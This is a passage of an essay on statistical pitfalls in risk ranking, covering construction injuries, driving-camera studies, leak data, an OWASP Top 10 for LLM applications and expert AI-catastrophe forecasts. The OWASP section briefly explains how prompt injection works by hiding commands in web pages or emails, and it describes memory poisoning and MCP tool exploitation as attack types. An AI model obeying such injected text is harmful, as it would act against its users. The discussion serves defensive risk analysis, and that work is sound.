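The 20% measures exposure, meaning the number of trips, hours or people at risk. An expert may know that roads are quieter at night without knowing by how much. If 30% of travel were at night, the night rate would be only 1.6 times the day rate.

*Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation* (Tixier, Hallowell and Rajagopalan, 2016) uses exposure to rank hazards on building sites. Most studies of construction safety rely on experts' ratings, but Tixier and colleagues argue that even experienced experts have seen few accidents and judge them with the usual biases. They used 814 injury reports from a company that works on industrial projects worldwide. Software marked which of 77 features of the work, such as a ladder or a slippery surface, each report mentioned. The researchers scored each injury from 12 for pain to 26,214 for a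 death, added up the scores for each feature, and divided each total by how often the company's observers had found that feature on site.

| Feature | Injuries | Exposure | Relative risk, actual injuries | Relative risk, worst plausible injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, pulling or handling | 141 | 31% | 49 | 439 |
| Steel sections | 112 | 35% | 33 | 281 |
| Unpowered tools | 102 | 44% | 24 | 352 |
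| Machinery | 40 | 8% | 67 | 3,159 |
| Reinforcing bars | 33 | 4% | 76 | 251 |
| Hazardous substances | 33 | 1% | 590 | 6,648 |

Hazardous substances were involved in fewer than a quarter as many injuries as lifting and handling, but they have by far the highest relative risk because workers were so rarely exposed to them. They would still rank first even if the true exposure were three times the recorded figure. Someone who ranked the features by the injuries they could remember would probably have put lifting and handling first.

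The method still depends on judgement. The severity scores, which come from earlier research, make one death count as much as 546 first-aid cases. For the last column, seven researchers had judged how bad each injury could have been at a slightly different time or place. For example, a hammer that fell from a scaffold and scratched a welder's arm counted as a permanent disablement, because it could have hit the welder's head. The team required 95% agreement between coders, and later research found that their ratings matched the amount of energy involved. Even so, machinery is slightly less risky than reinforcing bars when the scores use actual injuries, but more than 12 times as risky when they use the injuries the team judged possible.

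### Cameras in cars

Injury reports cover only the occasions when something went wrong, but a large American study also recorded uneventful driving. Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, analysed video from volunteers' own cars. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), more than 3,500 people at six sites drove for one to two years each, with cameras, sensors and radar running whenever the engine was on. They covered about 35 million miles and had more than 1,600 crashes, many of them only tyre strikes against a kerb. The researchers analysed the 905 crashes that caused injury or damage.

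The researchers compared these crashes with 19,732 short clips of ordinary driving, chosen at random in proportion to each driver's time on the road. Coders checked six seconds of each recording for distractions and a longer stretch for driving errors. The reference point was "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober.

The original paper reported odds ratios but not the counts behind them. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reconstructed those counts for handheld phone calls from a slightly later version of the database.

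| | Talking on a handheld phone | No distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 34 | 235 |
| Clips of ordinary driving | 626 | 9,420 |

The odds ratio is (34/235) / (626/9,420), or about 2.2. Because crashes are rare, this means a minute of driving while talking carried roughly 2.2 times the crash risk of a minute of undistracted driving.

The table below gives odds ratios for other activities from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The figures for speeding come from Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*. The last column multiplies the share of driving time by the odds ratio minus one. It estimates how many crashes each activity adds for every 100 that would happen if everyone drove like a model driver, assuming the activity causes the whole increase.

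| Activity | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of driving time | Added crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 12.8 (10.1–16.2) | 2.8% | 33 |
| Dialling a handheld phone | 12.2 (5.6–26.4) | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reading or writing | 9.9 (3.6–26.9) | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reaching for an object (not a phone) | 9.1 (6.5–12.6) | 1.1% | 9 |
| Looking at an object outside | 7.1 (4.8–10.4) | 0.9% | 5 |
| Texting | 6.1 (4.5–8.2) | 1.9% | 10 |
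| Talking on a handheld phone | 2.2 (1.6–3.1) | 3.2% | 4 |
| Eating | 1.8 (1.1–2.9) | 1.9% | 2 |

A panel of driving instructors could have ranked dialling as riskier than eating, but it could not have supplied the share of driving time spent on each activity. Without those shares, it could not have known that reaching for things adds about as many crashes as texting, or that dialling adds fewer than talking. A panel also could not have measured an unfamiliar risk, such as that of driving while visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated. Drivers in that state had nearly ten times the crash risk of model drivers.

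*Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016), a summary of the study by one of its researchers, notes that previous work had treated putting on make-up and attending to a child in the back seat as dangerous. A panel would probably have listed both as hazards. In the study, make-up hardly appeared in the crashes, and drivers who interacted with a child had a lower risk than model drivers. But few drivers put on make-up at any given moment, so a lack of crashes proves little, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Parents may also drive more carefully, or on easier roads, when a child is in the car, so the low ratio does not mean that turning round to talk to the child is safe.

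The clips of ordinary driving are also needed to judge how many crashes distraction caused. Drivers were doing something distracting in 68% of the crashes and 52% of the ordinary clips, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.0. Even if distraction caused the whole difference, it would account for only about a third of the crashes. Taken alone, the 68% is easily misread as showing that distraction is the main cause. Virginia Tech also reports that fatigue, error, impairment or distraction was present in nearly 90% of crashes, but this means little without the matching figure for ordinary driving.

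### Fair comparisons

A study can have the right denominator and still compare the wrong groups. Of the 34 drivers who crashed while talking on a handheld phone, 18 were also doing something else, such as adjusting a device. The drivers in the comparison group were doing nothing else. When Young removed everyone who was doing two things at once, 16 crashes and 534 ordinary clips remained, and the odds ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.2. When he instead kept everyone and compared talking with all driving without talking, the ratio was 1.4. Dingus had expected something like this, and remarks in his slides, *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, that using model driving for comparison would produce higher ratios.

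Young also removed every recording that contained a driving error, such as a bad turn, and the ratio fell below 1. After pooling his results with earlier studies, he estimated that talking on a phone reduces the risk of a crash by 28%. Removing these recordings is doubtful because, if a phone call makes a driver turn badly, the error is how the call causes the crash, and removing it hides the effect. Young's counts suggest that calls did not lead to many more errors, which appeared in 9% of ordinary clips with a call and 8% of those without a distraction. But in that case, errors could not have distorted the original comparison much either. Removing the recordings with errors also leaves at most 11 of the 34 crashes, so even a study of 35 million miles provides little evidence about whether phone calls affect crash risk.

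Confounding, a more general problem, occurs when something else affects the outcome and tends to accompany the supposed cause. For example, young drivers might both text more and crash more, which would make texting look more dangerous than it is. A study for the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, reduced this problem by comparing drivers with themselves. It matched each crash with up to four clips of the same driver from the previous three months, at a similar speed and in similar traffic, weather and road conditions. NHTSA, leaving out drivers struck from behind, reports that texting had an odds ratio of 2.5 in this study, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.5. Dingus and colleagues had found 6.1 using the same cars and cameras. NHTSA says the difference calls for more research. The lower figure is probably closer to the effect of texting itself, because the study's design rules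 out lasting differences between drivers.

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead when people choose when to take the risk. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV quotes another analysis of the American recordings, which found an odds ratio of 1.27 for handheld calls and 0.40 for hands-free ones. Neither was clearly different from 1, but in driving simulators phone conversations do make people drive worse. SWOV suggests that drivers on real roads save their calls for easy moments, such as waiting at traffic lights, whereas in a simulator researchers tell them when to call, so both results could be correct. If an employer required drivers to answer every call at once, the road data would underestimate the danger, because they come from drivers who could let the phone ring.

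### Causes that act together

Two causes interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects would predict. Young's counts contain a likely example. Compared with undistracted driving, talking alone had an odds ratio of 1.2, and other distractions without a call had a ratio of 2.1, calculated from the same counts. If the two effects simply multiplied, drivers doing both would have a ratio of about 2.5. Their actual ratio was 7.8, with an interval from 4.4 to 13.3.

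Part of the gap may arise simply because the tasks that people combine with a call, such as dialling, are among the most dangerous even without a call. The 18 crashes in this group are too few to estimate each task's risk separately.

An expert who ranks causes one at a time has no place to record an interaction, and a dataset may have too few cases to measure one. In a study where each of two causes is present in half the cases, measuring how one changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many cases as measuring a single effect of the same size. The 77 features in the construction reports also make 2,926 possible pairs, more than three for every report. An analyst who tests them all will find many patterns due to chance, so it helps if someone who knows the work chooses a few plausible pairs first. At the depot, the engineer could suggest looking at overfills that happened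 when the gauge stuck during a night delivery.

### Small leaks and major accidents

Large datasets can also show how losses vary in size, which is hard to learn from experience if a few losses are enormous. Suppose 900 out of every 1,000 leaks cost 1,000 euros each, 90 cost 10,000, nine cost 100,000 and one costs a million. The average is 3,700 euros, and the largest leak makes up more than a quarter of the total. A manager who has dealt with 100 leaks has a 90% chance of never having seen a million-euro one, and will probably underestimate the average. Even a log of 1,000 leaks has a 37% chance of not including one.

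Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Tixier and colleagues found a heavy tail in the risk scores of their construction reports and compared it with those of rainfall and hurricane damage. A report's score is the sum of the relative risks of the features it mentions, so any report that mentions a hazardous substance scores at least 590, while half of all reports score 57 or less. The 33 reports that mention one make up the top 4%. The tail therefore mainly reflects how rarely workers meet hazardous substances and is a poor guide to how large a loss can be, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. The researchers also simulated 100,000 scores by slightly varying the real ones, but the highest was only 740, compared with 709 in the reports. Simulation of this kind can fill gaps between recorded events, but it can't produce a type of disaster that nobody has recorded.

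Analysts in the process industries face the same shortage of large events. They often plot the frequency of leaks against their size, fit a curve and read off the frequency of the largest leaks. This assumes that large leaks are bigger versions of small ones. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, a paper for chemical engineers, Miller (2018) argues that large and small leaks mostly have different causes, and compares the practice to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. The databases consist largely of "weeps and seeps" from worn valve seals, pitted metal, ageing gaskets and poorly fitted instruments. Major accidents have causes such as brittle fracture, overpressure, design errors and mistakes in isolating equipment for maintenance.

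Without the small leaks, analysts have very little data. Miller says that some of the most relevant categories contain two large leaks, one or none. If a database contains one large leak, the 95% interval for the number to expect in a similar period runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper limit is about 220 times the lower. With 30 leaks, the interval runs from 20 to 43, and the upper limit is about twice the lower. Miller also says that some analysts quote the frequency of a 150-millimetre hole in a type of heat exchanger to four significant figures, although there may be no data on such holes.

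Sorting leaks by equipment can also point to the wrong remedy. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 involved a loosely fitted cover on a flange, a joint between two pipes. A database would record this as a flange leak, although the flange did not fail. The recognised causes included errors in work permits and in the handover between shifts. According to Miller, almost half of major leaks involve no failure of the equipment they are listed under. Some companies have replaced flanges with welded joints to lower their calculated risk, even though flanges make it easier to isolate, inspect and maintain equipment.

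Miller's main claim is plausible but not well tested. The list of major accidents contains famous cases and is not a systematic sample, and the two groups of causes overlap more than Miller's division suggests. A worker who leaves a cover loose and one who tightens a gasket's bolts badly have made similar mistakes, though Miller puts them in different groups. A better test would be to classify the causes of all large leaks in one database and of a random sample of small ones, then compare the proportions. Where the causes match, small leaks would be useful evidence about large ones. The depot's log of dripping gaskets might be evidence that fitters are careless with bolts, but not that the tank floor is about to split.

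Earlier camera studies of driving had a similar problem. They recorded so few crashes that researchers added near-crashes, which SWOV warns may have biased the results. This could explain why make-up and children once looked like more dangerous distractions. The 905 crashes are a better guide, but many were minor, so they may not reflect the causes of fatal crashes either.

### Incidents that nobody records

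Some causes rarely appear in the records. NHTSA explains that distraction often leaves no evidence for the police to find, and that drivers are reluctant to admit to it. American states also record distraction differently, so a difference between two states may come from their reporting forms. Sleepiness is equally hard to detect after a crash. *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) notes that official statistics attribute only 1% to 2% of American crashes to drowsy driving. From the recordings, Dingus reports that drivers' eyes were closing for long enough to indicate drowsiness in about 10% of crashes, compared with 6% of ordinary driving.

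Cameras also miss things. In the drowsiness study for the AAA Foundation, researchers had to leave out 204 of the 905 crashes, mostly because they could not see the driver's eyes for long enough, sometimes because of glare or dark glasses. Those are daytime problems, so the remaining crashes may include too many at night, when drivers are sleepier.

A larger dataset does not correct for incidents that go unreported. Suppose the depot has as many gasket leaks as overfills, but operators report nine in ten overfills and only three in ten gasket leaks. The log will contain three overfills for every gasket leak, whether it covers one depot or a thousand. If the manager then persuades operators to report every drip, gasket leaks will appear to triple. All voluntary records have this weakness, including records of AI incidents.

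Exposure can go unrecorded as well. Companies report the equipment involved in a leak, but Miller points out that nobody reports how many flanges did not leak, so analysts have to estimate that number. One such estimate had stayed the same for ten years even though the industry had changed.

Large datasets can mislead when the systems they describe have changed since the data were collected. After a leak, for example, engineers investigate and repair the cause, so the next leak is less likely to happen in the same way. The driving data date from 2010 to 2013, and phones and cars have changed a great deal since then, so an analyst could double the number of recordings from those years and still learn nothing about today's dashboards.

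### Coders who disagree

The entries in an accident database can be judgements even when they look like observations. One widely studied scheme for making these judgements is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has 19 categories in four tiers, from what the person at the controls did to how the organisation was run.

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 coders with similar training classify 95 causes from real accident reports on two occasions. Agreement was acceptable overall, both between coders and between each coder's two attempts. It was better for the tiers than for the categories, and it fell below the minimum standard for five of the 19 categories: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. A company might respond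 to skill-based errors with more practice and to decision errors with clearer procedures, but the coders could not reliably tell the two apart. The test was also easier than real coding, because the coders received a list of causes and did not have to find them in a report.

Hyttinen, Mazaheri and Kujala (2014), in *Effects of the Background and Experience on the Experts' Judgments*, tested that harder step. They gave reports on four ship groundings to six mariners and six maritime researchers, who listed the causes and diagrammed how they were connected. No two people drew the same diagram for the same accident, and some pairs of diagrams had no cause in common. The two groups still ranked the causes similarly across all four accidents, with a correlation of 0.71.

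But mariners chose more causes to do with navigation and the crew, while researchers chose more to do with the organisation and the environment. For one ship, all six mariners blamed an inadequate route plan and none of the six researchers did, though all twelve had read the same report. A safety model based on the mariners' answers would support better route planning, while one based on the researchers' answers would support clearer guidelines from shipping companies. Analysts who use accident reports to avoid expert disagreement may therefore find the same disagreement in the data, where it is harder to see.

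Coding can also go wrong if coders know how a recording ends. The odds ratio of 12.8 for speeding combined two categories. When Young separated them and removed other errors, distractions and impairments, the ratio was 5.4 for drivers who exceeded the speed limit and 71.5 for those who kept to the limit but drove too fast for the conditions. A coder can compare a driver's speed with the limit, but deciding whether it was too fast for the conditions requires an opinion about what speed was safe, and it is easier to call a speed unsafe after watching the car crash. Hindsight may therefore account for part of the 71.5 ratio. Researchers could test this by stopping each recording before the crash, so that coders could not tell which recordings ended in a crash and which showed ordinary driving.

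### What a larger sample cures

A larger sample reduces random error, in proportion to the square root of its size, but doesn't reduce bias. In the original analysis, the 95% interval for texting ran from 4.5 to 8.2. With a hundred times as many crashes and clips, it would have run from about 5.9 to 6.3. If the matched figure of 2.5 is right, the larger study's estimate would have been just as wrong, but its narrower interval would have made it much more convincing.

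More data doesn't correct coding errors either. Suppose 70% of errors at a company are failures of skill and 30% are bad decisions, and coders put one in five of each in the wrong category. The database will show 62% and 38%, whether it contains a thousand reports or a million. An analyst who knows how often coders make this mistake can recover the true 70%, so having experienced investigators recheck 200 reports may improve the estimate more than adding 20,000 new ones.

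| Fault | Do more records of the same kind cure it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance hides a small effect | Yes | Studying a group with a higher rate |
| Few cases combine two causes | Yes, but slowly | Choosing a few combinations in advance |
| Exposure is unknown | No | Counting trips, hours or deliveries |
| People don't report incidents | No | Searching for every incident at a few sites |
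| Another factor confounds the comparison | No | Matching cases, or assigning people at random |
| Coders misclassify causes | No | Rechecking a sample, and hiding outcomes from coders |
| The system has changed | No | Using recent records, and asking experts what still applies |
| Small events stand in for large ones | No | Comparing their causes |

Most of these remedies depend on people who know the system. A statistician can match deliveries on any feature in the log, but may need the fitter to say that drivers hurry on Friday afternoons. The statistician can then check whether the fitter is right, but only if the manager records the time, driver and tank level for every delivery, including those without a leak.

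## A test case: an expert ranking of AI security risks

People who defend software against attack face the same problem as the depot, on a larger scale. They must decide which weaknesses to fix first, and their records of past incidents are long but patchy. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks, including a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (AI systems that read and write text). Companies use this Top 10 to decide which risks need a safeguard, a test or an audit.

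*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert ranking behind the latest list with records of real incidents. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance, and each risk's place was its median rank. Ten of the candidates came from the previous list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that OWASP had folded into broader ones. Lambros co-leads the OWASP project and Wilson founded it, so they were checking their own group's work. They published their labels and code, which lets others check it too.

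### Labelling the incidents

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incidents and labelled 6,639 of them. Of the labelled incidents, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of news reports about harm from AI. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately assigned each incident to one of the 20 risks, or to none.

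One author then made an answer key for 1,200 incidents, labelling each from its text alone before looking at the models' votes and making a final decision. Labelling the text first should keep the models' mistakes out of the key, but it only partly worked. The author's first label differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75%), while the final label differed in only 553. So in at least 347 cases, the author disagreed with the models at first and then adopted their answer. Some of those changes were probably good corrections, but they make the key less independent of the models it is supposed to test. Nobody else labelled the incidents, so the key's reliability is unknown.

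Lambros and Wilson also tried the labelling on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had selected and labelled. It reproduced 26% of that group's labels. They call this modest corroboration, but nearly three in four labels differed. In both comparisons, people who had not seen the models' answers agreed with the models only about a quarter of the time.

Lambros and Wilson blame ambiguous categories for the reviewer's disagreements with the models. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that works through images. They may be right, and the 1,200 incidents may have included an unusually large share of hard cases. But if people can't tell which category an incident belongs to, the count in each category is uncertain too.

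### Correcting the counts

The researchers did not use the raw counts. They corrected them using two measures of labelling error. Precision is the share of incidents with a given label that really belong there, and recall is the share of incidents belonging there that got the label. Multiplying the labelled count by precision gives the number of correct labels. That number is also the true count multiplied by recall, so

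true count = labelled count × precision / recall.

Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some applications use to search documents. If the models gave 100 incidents the second label, about 13 would belong there. If the models also missed half of the real cases (a recall of 50%), the true count would be about 13/0.5 = 26. The corrected count exceeds the labelled count only if recall is lower than precision.

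Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision "get large upward corrections" because much of their count is misclassification. This is backwards, since wrongly included incidents are a reason to lower a count. Elsewhere they correctly describe the adjustment for misclassified incidents as downward, at least for categories with precision above 50%. The mistake may be only in the explanation, because the statistical model could still apply the right formula. But anyone who believed the explanation would think a risk more common because the models that classified the incidents were bad at recognising it.

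An assumption about recall could distort the ranking more. For 16 of the 20 risks, the researchers had no measurements of recall or precision for the AIAAIC news reports, so they assumed a recall of about 1% and an average precision of 50%. With those values, every labelled report counts as 0.5/0.01 = 50 real incidents. Lambros and Wilson call the 1% figure conservative, but assuming a lower recall makes the estimate higher.

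The assumption is also very vague. It is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 101, which is what someone with no initial opinion would believe after the models had missed 100 incidents out of 100. Its central 95% interval for recall runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, so each correct label could stand for between 28 and about 4,000 real incidents. That range covers a factor of about 140, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

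### Where the votes and the incidents disagree

The expert ranking and the incident ranking had a weighted kappa of only 0.20, where the weighting penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the real agreement could be anywhere from worse than chance to moderate. The comparison covered only 17 risks, because the researchers could not estimate recall for the other three. The table gives the five largest mismatches, with 90% intervals.

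| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two intervals overlap for every risk except the first two. For the other three, the incident data are too uncertain to rule out a rank close to the experts'.

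Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. An attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email, and the model may follow it. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers know this attack well and defend against it, so few attempts succeed and get reported. If so, the low count reflects the defences, and a company would be wrong to drop them because of it.

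This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Most of the records are entries in vulnerability databases, which list flaws in software whether or not anyone has exploited them, so they are a poor measure of how many attacks succeed. Each incident also gets only one label. If an attacker uses prompt injection to steal customer data, the models may label the incident as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks near the top of both lists. Allowing two labels, one for the method and one for the harm, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the single-label rule.

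The researchers attribute misinformation's second place to the large volume of deepfakes and disinformation in the AIAAIC reports. But there are only 342 AIAAIC reports on all subjects, about 5% of the total, so they could put misinformation second only if the correction greatly increased their weight. If misinformation is one of the 16 risks with an assumed recall of 1%, 100 AIAAIC reports about it would count as 5,000 incidents, almost as many as all the records from the vulnerability databases. Alternatively, software flaws may have been mislabelled as misinformation, and Lambros and Wilson do say that the labelling put too many records in that category. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the experts underrated misinformation.

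The explanation for weaponised abuse has the same problem. The researchers attribute its 863 incidents to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. Even if every AIAAIC report were in this category, at least 521 of the 863 would still come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which contain few deepfakes. Similarly, they describe 2,394 out-of-scope incidents as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition and biased hiring tools, but at least 2,052 of those must come from the vulnerability databases. Somebody needs to read a sample of these incidents.

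The remaining two risks are new. Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information in what an AI assistant stores between conversations. The other risk involves MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools. An attacker may be able to exploit that connection. Lambros and Wilson think that the public record has not caught up with these threats. The labelling may have contributed, since Llama 405B came out before MCP existed. The experts may also have overrated what they had recently been reading about, a bias that the researchers mention. If the experts saw a real danger early, the number of incidents per application that uses memory or MCP should rise, whereas it should stay low as use grows if they were following a fashion.

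### What "robust" means

The 2026 list combines both rankings, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The researchers put the two on a common scale and repeated the calculation 16,000 times to allow for uncertainty. A simplified version using only the ranks gives prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. In this version, misinformation would rank above prompt injection if the vote's weight fell below about 45%. In the published list, prompt injection is first and misinformation seventh.

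So the weights matter, and nobody derived them from how accurate either source had been. Lambros and Wilson give some good reasons for trusting the incident data less, such as uneven detection. But they also cite the data's weak agreement with the experts, which is circular in a study meant to check the experts, because the more the data contradicted the experts' vote, the less the data would count.

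Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust. They defined what would count as an improvement on the original labels, then had four language models relabel the test incidents. On balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common categories equally, the original labels scored 0.863 and the four models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. In a further check, the order of the categories by number of incidents had a correlation of 0.918 with the order in the answer key.

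These tests concern how the incidents were sorted and did not use the practitioners' votes. Suppose the depot's log contradicts the fitter's ranking, and four more clerks sort the same log and get the same order. Their agreement makes the log more credible, but not the fitter's ranking. If anything, a reliable incident ranking makes the disagreement with the experts harder to dismiss.

The tests were also less demanding than they sound. The paper calls the four models "frontier" classifiers, but all date from 2024 or 2025 and were well behind the best models by August 2026. Three of the four are the same models whose votes determined the labels. The paper also reports that the models' consensus put over a third of the incidents out of scope, but says elsewhere that the classifier behind the ranking never uses that label. If these are two different classifiers, the accuracy of one is not evidence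 that the other's labels are correct.

Even perfect labels would not show whether the experts were right, because the practitioners scored importance and the researchers counted incidents. Raw counts also depend on exposure and reporting, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and the correction for labelling error does not account for either.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The OWASP practitioners' judgements could be compared with some records, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes that have mostly not happened. The Delphi study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than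 a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

Assuming that governments and companies took no extra measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

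The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not cover errors the experts share, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

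The definition of catastrophe may also have raised some of the figures. The researchers increased the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Even if such a risk got no worse, it would cost over $50 billion in five years. An expert who added up the losses could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting close to a million deaths, while one who imagined a single disaster might give a much lower probability. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments used a definition that required about 800 million deaths, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Because the definitions differ, the gap between their estimates and the experts' does not measure how far the two groups disagree.

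The Delphi panel also ranked false information among its five most severe risks, while the OWASP practitioners ranked misinformation thirteenth out of 20. Both rankings could be right, because the panel was considering harm to society and the practitioners were considering weaknesses in an application.

No incident record can yet test the Delphi estimates, partly because their five-year period ends in 2030. Even then, the outcome for a single risk would provide little evidence. If an expert gives a risk a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that period and a sceptic gives it 1%, the expert's probability of no catastrophe is 90% and the sceptic's is 99%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic's estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

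Considering the risks together might provide a stronger test, but only if we knew how they were related. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, and five years without one would be strong evidence against the experts' estimates. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, that probability could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, and five years without one would be weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer from the 18 figures that a catastrophe is likely.

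Data on smaller incidents cannot easily make up for the lack of data on catastrophes. A count of AI-assisted scams, for example, is of little use for estimating the risk from biological weapons. For risks such as the centralisation of power, people might never agree on whether the catastrophe had happened.

### Checking a risk model without outcomes

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the difficulty of validating AI risk models. Analysts can check flood models against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes they want to model have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. They cannot show that a model is valid without testing it, but waiting for the catastrophes to happen would defeat the model's purpose.

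The participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. A model of an AI-assisted cyberattack might include an estimate of how much an AI system helps a novice break into a network. Researchers can measure this in an uplift study, where they compare novices who have access to the system with novices who don't. They can then compare the result with the model's estimate before using the result to improve the model.

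There is already some evidence that this can expose mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated the uplift that AI gives in biology. However, correct estimates for each step would not validate the whole chain. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but up to 50% of the time if the same skill decides them all. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, although an AI system good at one step is likely to be good at others. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs whose relationship someone would have to estimate.

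The workshop also proposed varying each input to see whether the answer changes. This shows which uncertainties matter, although an answer that stays the same can still be wrong. It also proposed listing every assumption with its evidence, and revising the model both on fixed dates and whenever something overturns an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Such a list in the OWASP study would have let readers see at once which ranks depended on the assumed recall of 1%.

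Finally, participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the size of a risk but agree about which safeguard reduces it most, a decision-maker may not need to know the size. This reasoning is sound if the models don't share the same mistake. Participants also considered having language models act as experts, which would be cheaper. But the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risks they were meant to measure, and people would still need to check them against outcomes.

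### Forecasts that met their outcomes

Some forecasts about AI have been easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI scored an earlier survey of 421 people, most of whom came through an AI newsletter and social media. The first four rows below come from Todd and the rest from Epoch AI.

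| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026: Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026: Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026: superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics: AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
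| FrontierMath, end of 2025: survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025: survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security tasks), end of 2025: survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025: survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025: survey median | 2% | 0.6% |

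Todd's conclusion holds for most of these, and the mathematics forecast was wrong by almost three decades. But the survey respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath and too optimistic about software repairs. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The choice of panel evidently made a large difference. Todd considered himself more bullish than most forecasters on his panel, yet the survey respondents had predicted a higher FrontierMath score for a year earlier.

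The misses are also weaker evidence about forecasting skill than the same number of independent misses would be. A single burst of AI progress made many forecasts too low at once, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to several. Anyone who always predicted faster progress would have scored well in this period, even without understanding why progress was fast.

Forecasters who underestimate a technology's abilities can still overestimate its consequences, so these forecasts don't show that the Delphi experts also guessed too low. Most of the forecasts concern what AI can do, and a catastrophe requires much more, such as someone misusing the system or a failure to contain it. The survey respondents overestimated public concern threefold, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

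The results weaken one argument against the Delphi experts. Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of extreme outcomes than specialists do, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may be less well calibrated. If superforecasters did worst on AI progress, their record on other subjects is a poor reason to prefer their lower figures here, although this doesn't show that the specialists' figures are right.

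### How each view reads the evidence

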